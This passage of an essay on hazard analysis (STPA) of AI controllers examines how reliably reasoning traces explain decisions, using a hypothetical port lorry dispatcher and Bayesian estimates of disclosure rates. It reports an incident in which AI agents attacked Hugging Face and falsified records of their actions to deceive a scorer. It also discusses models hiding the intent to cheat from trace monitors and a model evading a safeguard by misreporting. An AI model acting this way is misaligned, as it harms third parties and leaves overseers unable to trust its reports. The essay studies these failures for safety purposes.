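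Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning traces. An unreleased research model produced about 95% of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, produced nearly all the rest.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents had already found a way to produce the proof without carrying out the task, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any proof obtained in the wrong way. Many were also confident that their own task had no legitimate solution, so someone else's solution would have been of little use.

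The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not included this check, and as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents could have passed with what they already had. Like the Mars Polar Lander's error, this was a flaw in the process model. A record of only the agents' actions shows an attack on another company, but not the mistaken belief about the scoring program that led to it.

The false belief explains why information about the scorer seemed valuable, but not why the agents were willing to attack a company to get it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Like the models that noticed an impossible margin of error and used the figure anyway, the agents made a correct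 observation in their traces but did not act on it.

The traces do not show why the agents were inclined to help. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain it, but the agreed scope of the investigation excluded this question. An analyst who stops at "wanted to help its peers" has described the control algorithm but has not yet found a cause that the developer could remove.

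Wijk and colleagues also looked at why many agents wanted to falsify the record of their own actions. In every case they examined, the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. That distinction matters a good deal in judging how alarming the behavior is, and the evidence for it is almost entirely what the agents wrote.

A strict automatic search found this interest in at least 20% of the agents. Earlier, looser searches found it in about 50%, but they also included some other kinds of tampering with the scorer.

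### What the investigators could check

To find out whether they were missing much, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They estimate that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because many transcripts had gaps, they think they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers about the incident and how the company had assembled the data.

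Much of the reconstruction came from following messages back to the agents that wrote and read them. This gives two records of the same episode, the agents' traces and their messages on the board. The records are not fully independent, since the same model wrote both, but they had different audiences. An agent misleading its peers might have written one thing in its trace and another on the board.

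The agents' actions give further support. One agent coordinated much of the group's work, and most of the jobs it assigned involved making a false result look legitimate to the scorer. This work would have been wasted if the agents had only wanted answers. Interest in Hugging Face also fell after the attack revealed little about the scorer, but many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, which weakens this evidence. Some agents risked failing their own task to run an experiment for the group. This is consistent with an inclination to help others, although recruiters often looked for volunteers with little to lose.

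Investigators could not run the most useful check, which was to repeat the task with one added sentence stating that the scorer does not read transcripts. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, and stated that its own researchers could not use it either. The rerun would have shown that the false belief was a cause of the attack if the agents had submitted their proof and stopped, or that the stated motive was wrong or incomplete if they had still attacked Hugging Face. Without the model, the investigators were in much the same position as the people who had to work out what the Asiana pilot believed about his autothrottle.

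They also could not read most of the material themselves. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarise them. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with mistakes they did not catch for some time. In one case, it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

More subtly, GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's files a harmless-sounding description, and the first summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. A second review suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues worry that such summaries made the agents' reasoning look better than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol had also been one of the models in the attack. The researchers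 saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

The investigators also could not assume that the record of actions, which they would normally check a report against, was accurate. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained commands or results that an agent had deliberately falsified. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests. They searched for larger ones and found none, but could not rule out having missed some. They say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

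The belief about the scorer is the best-supported motive, because the traces, the messages and the direction of the agents' work all point to it. It is less clear why the agents gave so little weight to their own ethical objections. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a fuller inquiry would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledges that such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

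### Getting hold of the trace

Few analysts will get as much access as these three investigators did. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from raw traces, but OpenAI, citing its intellectual property, limited the public version to 30. The public report paraphrases the rest, and in some of the paraphrases the investigators mark where they were unsure what the agent had meant.

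A company that buys access to a model may get only a summary of each trace, or nothing. Even an accurate summary can omit what a hazard analyst is looking for. Suppose the raw trace in the cooling plant contains the line "cooler air within the hour, and they want the bill kept down anyway", and the summary gives this as "decided that one chiller was enough in view of the forecast". The summary keeps the forecast, which was the main stated reason, but omits the bill, which was the factor that decided the action. An analyst who has only summaries cannot tell whether the bill was missing from the raw trace or was lost in summarizing.

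Access to a model's raw reasoning traces is less helpful if training has changed what they contain. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for traces that revealed an intention to cheat, it could learn to keep cheating without writing the intention down. OpenAI therefore hides traces from the automated graders that score its models during training, so that the models are not rewarded for making their reasoning look good.

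That policy may have helped the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The agents made elaborate plans to falsify the record of their actions because they assumed a scorer would read it, but they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Wijk and colleagues are not sure why the agents didn't try harder to disguise their reasoning, but one guess is that they had learned in training not to worry about scorers reading it.

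Keeping graders away from the trace does not seem to be enough to preserve its value. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a decrease in the *monitorability* of its GPT-6 Astra model, which is how well someone reading the trace can detect or predict something about the model's behaviour. For example, a more capable model may have less need to write things down, or training on the answers may have changed the traces too.

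An analyst cannot assume that a newer model's traces are at least as informative as the old one's. If a plant's safety case depends on reading traces, a routine upgrade could weaken that case while improving the controller's performance, and the people running the plant might notice only the improvement.

### When the answer may be used to assign blame

An operator questioned after an accident knows that an employer, a regulator or a court may read the answer. The operator therefore has good reason to describe the written procedure and leave out the shortcut that everyone takes on the night shift. The analyst can at least guess the direction of this bias. Investigators can also reduce the pressure by promising confidentiality and keeping safety interviews separate from disciplinary ones. An operator who trusts the promise may then mention the shortcut.

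Training that penalises bad-looking traces would push a model's reports towards respectable reasons, much as fear of losing a job does with operators. This pressure acts during training, before the incident, so an investigator cannot remove it by promising confidentiality in the interview. Warnings about monitoring did not reliably make models disclose more, and there is no obvious reason why such a promise would work better.

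With a deployed model, it is mainly the company that owns it that fears blame. That company also holds the traces, decides who may read them and can withdraw the model from use. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report on Hugging Face, although Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, nothing important to their conclusions was lost. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and they write that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

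## Using traces and self-explanations in an STPA

Hazard analysts do not always question the people whose decisions they analyse. One example is the study of port traffic by Phillips and colleagues, which laid out France's three questions. When a container terminal in a busy Dutch port closes because of high winds, an IT failure or lack of space, lorries build up outside it and block the way to other terminals. Road signs divert them to a holding area, but many drivers ignore the signs and the port cannot force them to go there because of the road layout, so the managers wanted another solution.

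Phillips and colleagues found 92 unsafe control actions and over 400 loss scenarios using port documents and three two-hour interviews with two representatives of the port's management. They had not yet interviewed any drivers. To explain why a driver would head for a closed terminal, they answered France's prompts themselves, based on what they knew of the system and of a driver's situation.

Their answers are sensible. A driver may not notice the signs, may think the terminal is about to reopen, or may have heard that drivers who ignore the diversion get in sooner. Some may drive to the gate to see whether it is open. But the study cannot show how common each reason is, and the reasons call for different remedies. Bigger signs would help a driver who missed the old ones, but not one who expects to lose a place in the queue by going to the holding area.

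This defect is less serious than it sounds, because an analyst can design against a loss scenario without proving it. Phillips and colleagues proposed 29 measures meant to address all 400 or so scenarios. The greater risk is that the list omits a scenario that a driver might have mentioned within minutes but that neither the analysts nor the managers thought of. Harrington has written scenario templates that help engineers without human-factors training find more scenarios, but the engineers still supply the answers.

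A fair comparison for a model's trace is therefore often an analyst's informed guess rather than a careful think-aloud protocol. By that standard, even a trace that omits most of the influences on a decision could be useful.

### What analysts enter for an AI controller

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) presents three case studies, one of which covers a system under development that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes. Its developers use reinforcement learning, in which a formula called the *reward* scores the results of the system's actions and training adjusts the system to score higher. Rismani and colleagues describe this kind of controller's process model as a map of its environment and its control algorithm as a reward model.

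A reward expresses what the developers wanted to encourage, which may differ from the rule the system learned. Suppose the reward adds a point for every hour a patient's blood sugar stays in the healthy range and subtracts 20 if it falls dangerously low. One system might learn to dose according to measured blood sugar, and another to dose at half past twelve because nearly all the patients in its training data ate lunch then. Both could score well, and an analyst would enter the same reward for both. But if a patient skips lunch, the system that doses by the clock gives a dangerous dose, and the reward formula would not lead the analyst to that scenario.

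Some systems do use a reward formula when they act, by predicting the results of several actions and choosing the one with the best score. The formula is then part of the control algorithm, although the predictions may still come from something the system learned. Rismani and colleagues write that developers choose the design and the training data but do not control what the model learns and sometimes do not understand it.

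Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) avoid the question in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, which studies a human controller supervising a process that contains AI and leaves automated AI controllers out of scope. The AI's decision logic still matters, because the human needs a correct process model of the AI. In one scenario, the AI's goals differ from those the controller assumes, and it obeys a command only when doing so doesn't interfere with its own goals.

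*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) analyses an app in which a language model recommends hiking trails. The paper treats the model as an unreliable component. Its example loss scenarios explain why data scientists might upgrade the model too hastily, but not why the model would recommend a dangerous trail.

Analyses from 2026 treat language models as controllers. *Who Analyses the Analyser* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses a language model to carry out hazard analyses. The hazards it identifies include unlogged calls to the model and reports emailed with unresolved errors. It addresses each hazard with a constraint that the surrounding software enforces.

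*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to describing how a model decides. It analyses a coding agent at an imaginary AI company. In one of its loss scenarios, the agent's learned policy puts finishing a task ahead of a signal to stop, which is a claim about the agent's control algorithm. That claim came from public documents and from a language model, which drafted about 250 scenarios that a second instance of the model then grouped into about 30 types. Carlucci and colleagues warn that the language model's help may have skewed which scenarios they considered. Automated monitors at the imaginary company read the agent's chain of thought, so the analysis treats traces as a form of feedback, not as evidence of how the agent decides.

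A limited search found no published STPA that used traces in that way. The nearest work is *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (Østensen, Mino Calero et al., 2026), an experiment in which five language models regulated the temperature of a box about half a metre wide. Every minute, each model set a heater and a fan and gave a short explanation. The best, Qwen-3 14B, missed the target by an average of 0.086 °C. The smallest, Gemma-3 1B, consistently confused the effects of the heater and the fan. Small models also sometimes explained correctly that the temperature needed no change and then turned on the fan.

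Østensen and colleagues judged whether the explanations made physical sense and matched the actions, and they caution that an explanation may not reflect how the model reached its output. In one case, the cause of the model's behaviour remains unclear even though both its actions and its explanations were recorded. When the instructions discouraged use of the heater, Mistral 7B almost stopped heating and missed the target temperature by 6.5 °C on average. Østensen and colleagues attribute this to a misunderstanding of what the fan does. But the instructions ranked minimal heater use above the correct temperature, so Mistral may have been following them literally. A misunderstanding of the fan would be a fault in the process model, whereas a literal reading would point to badly written instructions. Rerunning the case with the priorities reversed would help show which it was.

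### A hypothetical lorry dispatcher

Suppose a port has a language model direct lorries. Everything in this example is invented, including the test results. At 14:00 the model must send a lorry either to Terminal B or to the holding area, and its input contains the following information:

- Terminal B will stop admitting lorries at 14:30 because of high winds.
- The drive takes 25 minutes.
- A traffic report shows a 15-minute queue on the approach road.
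- Another driver has sent a message that Terminal B is "still taking trucks".
- The lorry is carrying goods for a priority customer.

The model's standing instructions are to avoid delays for priority customers and never to send a lorry to a terminal that will be closed when it arrives. The model sends the lorry to Terminal B, and the lorry reaches the gate at 14:40. The unsafe control action is directing a lorry to a terminal that will close before it arrives.

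The model's trace gives the gate's closing time as 14:30, calculates that the lorry will arrive at 14:25, and concludes that the lorry can go. When the analyst later asks why it chose Terminal B, the model's answer gives the same reason and adds that a driver had confirmed the terminal was open. The analyst then runs the original case 20 times and each of several altered versions 20 times.

| Change to the input | Runs in which the model chose Terminal B |
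|---|---|
| None | 18 of 20 |
| Change the lorry's registration number | 17 of 20 |
| Raise the queue in the traffic report to 60 minutes | 18 of 20 |
| Give the journey time as 40 minutes, including the queue | 11 of 20 |
| Remove the driver's message | 18 of 20 |
| Remove the priority label | 5 of 20 |
| Give the journey time as 40 minutes and remove the priority label | 0 of 20 |

The registration number should not matter, so the difference between 18 and 17 is probably due to chance. The fall from 18 to 11 probably isn't, because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in only about 3% of such comparisons.

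The analyst can now apply France's questions to this material, starting with what the model believed. According to the trace, it believed that the lorry would arrive at 14:25. The tests support this, because the model chose Terminal B less often when the input gave the full 40 minutes. The mistaken arrival time therefore seems to have contributed to the decision.

The next question is how the model formed that belief. The traffic report was in its input, but the trace does not mention the queue, and lengthening the queue to an hour made no difference. The model apparently did not use the report. Asking the model would be a weak check, because it could claim to have considered the traffic whether or not it had.

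The trace and the self-explanation both imply that the model chose its action by a simple rule, sending the lorry if it would arrive before the gate closed, but the tests contradict this. Even with a journey time of 40 minutes in its input, the model chose Terminal B in 11 of 20 runs. It never chose Terminal B after the analyst also removed the priority label, yet neither the trace nor the self-explanation mentions the priority customer.

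| Loss scenario | Support | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The model leaves out the queue and believes the lorry will arrive before closing time | The trace, and the tests of journey time and queue | Have ordinary software calculate the arrival time |
| The model sends a priority lorry although its input shows that the lorry will arrive too late | Tests only | Have software block late dispatches, and reword the instruction about priority customers |
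| The model trusts a driver's message over the closing notice | Self-explanation only; removing the message had no visible effect | Test a message that contradicts the notice |
| The model believes that the terminal is about to reopen | Nothing from the model; Phillips and colleagues listed it for drivers | Test cases in which the wind is dropping |
| The terminal closes suddenly while the lorry is on its way | Nothing from the model; Phillips and colleagues listed sudden closures | Give the model a way to redirect lorries already on the road |

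An analyst who had relied on the trace would have corrected only the arrival time, and the model would still have sent this lorry to Terminal B about half the time.

The driver's message stays on the list although removing it changed nothing. In the original case, the priority label and the mistaken arrival time already favoured Terminal B, so the message may have added little. It could matter more in a closer decision, such as one involving an ordinary customer.

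### How much a mention or an omission should count

An analyst who has only a trace needs to know how far its failure to mention the priority label should reduce suspicion of the label. The answer depends on three numbers:

- the probability, before anyone reads the trace, that the factor drives the decision
- the disclosure rate, which is how often the trace mentions the factor when it does drive the decision
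- the false-mention rate, which is how often the trace mentions the factor when it does not

Suppose the starting probability is 0.3, the disclosure rate is 25% and the false-mention rate is 5%. Out of 1,000 such factors, 300 drive the decision, and 75 of those appear in the traces. Of the 700 that do not drive it, 35 also appear. So 75 of the 110 mentioned factors drive the decision, and a mention raises the probability from 0.3 to about 0.68. Of the 890 omitted factors, 225 drive the decision, so an omission lowers the probability only to about 0.25.

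The general formula for a mention is:

probability after a mention = (starting probability × disclosure rate) ÷ [(starting probability × disclosure rate) + (1 − starting probability) × false-mention rate]

For an omission, replace each of the two rates with one minus that rate.

| Disclosure rate | Probability after a mention | Probability after an omission |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.04 |

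Chen and colleagues measured a disclosure rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the other two numbers are assumptions, and the false-mention rate has a large effect on the result. If a dispatcher mentions the closing time in half of the traces where it made no difference, a mention raises the probability that the closing time mattered only from 0.3 to 0.44, even at 90% disclosure. False mentions can be even more frequent in people's reports, as with Nisbett and Wilson's readers and the messy crib. An analyst can estimate a model's false-mention rate by removing factors one at a time and counting how often its traces had mentioned those that made no difference.

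Collecting more traces only partly makes up for a low disclosure rate, because the traces all come from the same parameters and the same input. Whatever led the model to leave out the label once will probably do so again. If ten traces were independent and none mentioned the label, the probability would fall from 0.3 to about 0.04, even with 25% disclosure. In the extreme case, where a model either always mentions a certain kind of factor or never does, ten traces give the analyst no more information than one, and the probability stays at 0.25. Zaman and Srivastava resampled traces and found that real models fall somewhere in between.

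Repeated runs are better for measuring how often a model takes an action on a given input, as in the dispatcher tests. But those 20 runs cover only one lorry on one afternoon. To learn how the model treats priority customers in general, the analyst would also have to vary the terminal, the weather and the time of day.

Disclosure rates measured in laboratories may also not apply to a particular port. Most come from experiments that add hints to exam questions, where the hint is not a legitimate basis for the answer. A priority label is a legitimate part of a dispatcher's work, so a model might mention it more readily, or less readily because it seems too ordinary to mention. The experiments also count cases in which one factor changed the answer, while at the port several factors may each contribute a little. The port may use a newer model than the laboratory tested.

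The analyst can measure a local rate instead. For example, the analyst could add to some inputs a note that the customer complained yesterday, find the cases where the note changes the decision, and calculate the share of those cases whose traces mention the complaint. That rate would be a reasonable guide to similar influences, such as the priority label, but a poor guide to how the model reads a traffic report.

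### Opening and closing a scenario

These figures support a working rule that analysts may use a model's report to add a loss scenario to the list for testing, but not to remove one without a test or a safeguard. At a 25% disclosure rate, mentioning a factor more than doubles the probability that it matters, while omitting it hardly changes that probability.

Keeping a doubtful scenario is also safer, because testing a false one wastes a few runs of the model, while wrongly dropping one may lead to an accident.

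The rule also gives some protection against being swayed by a persuasive account. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a reviewer who reads an agent's rationale alongside its code may confirm what the agent meant to do without evaluating the code independently. They inferred this from public descriptions of how companies work and have not observed it. A hazard analyst with a fluent trace is in a similar position, and a simple precaution is to write a first list of scenarios before reading the trace.

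One objection is that the list of scenarios soon becomes unmanageable if any remark in a trace can add to it but none can remove anything. The port study already had over 400 scenarios. With more, the analyst would have less time for each and might examine the serious ones less carefully.

The rule also discards good evidence when disclosure is high. At a rate of 90%, an omission lowers the probability from 0.3 to 0.04. Few investigators would ignore such an omission from a human witness. An omission is even stronger evidence when the model cannot do the work without writing it out. METR's tests found almost no failures when a model needed its trace to use a clue. If the dispatcher has to fit 40 lorries into the remaining slots at six terminals, and its trace contains no working for Terminal F, the analyst has good reason to think that the dispatcher never planned for Terminal F.

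Both objections have merit, but neither requires the analyst to close a scenario on the basis of a trace alone. If a trace omits a factor, the analyst can test the related scenario later, which solves most of the workload problem and still uses the evidence. If the analyst has measured a high disclosure rate for the same kind of factor on the same model version, it may be reasonable to leave a minor scenario untested. A 4% chance of having missed a cause is tolerable if the result is a late container, but not if the lorry is carrying chlorine.

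Opening a scenario also doesn't mean accepting it. The self-explanation in the example opened a scenario about drivers' messages. An analyst who acted on it before any test supported it might have stopped the model from reading those messages, and the port would have lost a source of warnings.

Tests cannot rule out a scenario with certainty either. If the dispatcher makes no mistake in 60 runs of a case, its true error rate could still be as high as 5%, because a model with that rate would complete 60 runs without a mistake about one time in 20. When a loss would be severe, the analyst may need a safeguard that works whatever the model decides.

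### Testing and constraining the model instead

If a safeguard works whatever the model decides, the analyst may not need to know the decision logic. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) takes roughly this view. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a work meeting to make room, then reveals the reason in an email to colleagues.

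Doshi and colleagues use STPA to derive requirements, such as keeping private details out of emails, and turn these into exact rules about what information may reach which tool. Separate software checks each action before it happens and blocks any that break a rule, regardless of the reason for the action. When they tested this on a formal model of such a system, an automatic search found leaks without the rules and none with them. They had not yet built the checking software for real agents.

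The same approach works well in the port. A program could add the queuing time to the driving time and block the dispatch of any lorry that would arrive after the gate closes. This would have stopped the lorry in the example whether the cause was the mistaken arrival time, the priority customer or the driver's message, so the analyst would not have needed to know which.

A port could also test the model, without needing traces, by running it on thousands of past afternoons and counting how often it sends a lorry to a closed terminal.

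Someone still has to decide what to test and what to forbid. Ten features that are each present or absent make 1,024 combinations, and 20 make over a million, so an analyst has to choose which to test. Past afternoons contain only the combinations that have already happened, but a stray remark in a trace may suggest one that nobody had considered. Doshi and colleagues make a related point, that screening outgoing emails with a language model works only if someone has anticipated the problem. Their own rules also depend on foresight, since a rule about closing times would not stop the dispatcher from sending 50 lorries to a holding area with room for 30.

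Safeguards also depend on the information they receive. If the notice of closure arrives late, the program will let the lorry through. If the program relies on an arrival time that the model supplies, a model that favours priority customers could pass the check by leaving the queue out of its estimate. Carlucci and colleagues include this type of failure in their loss scenarios, as a controlled process that finds a way around a restriction. Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with narrow tasks, since exact requirements are hard to state for an agent that can do almost anything, and they accept that agents may be unsuitable for some high-stakes settings.

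When a port can write an exact rule and check it against reliable data, the rule is better protection than any account of the model's reasoning. The model's decision logic is still worth investigating because one fault can cause several unsafe actions. A rule that blocks late arrivals at Terminal B does not change how the model treats priority customers. An analyst who knows that a priority label can outweigh a closing time has a reason to check whether it can also outweigh a bridge's weight limit.
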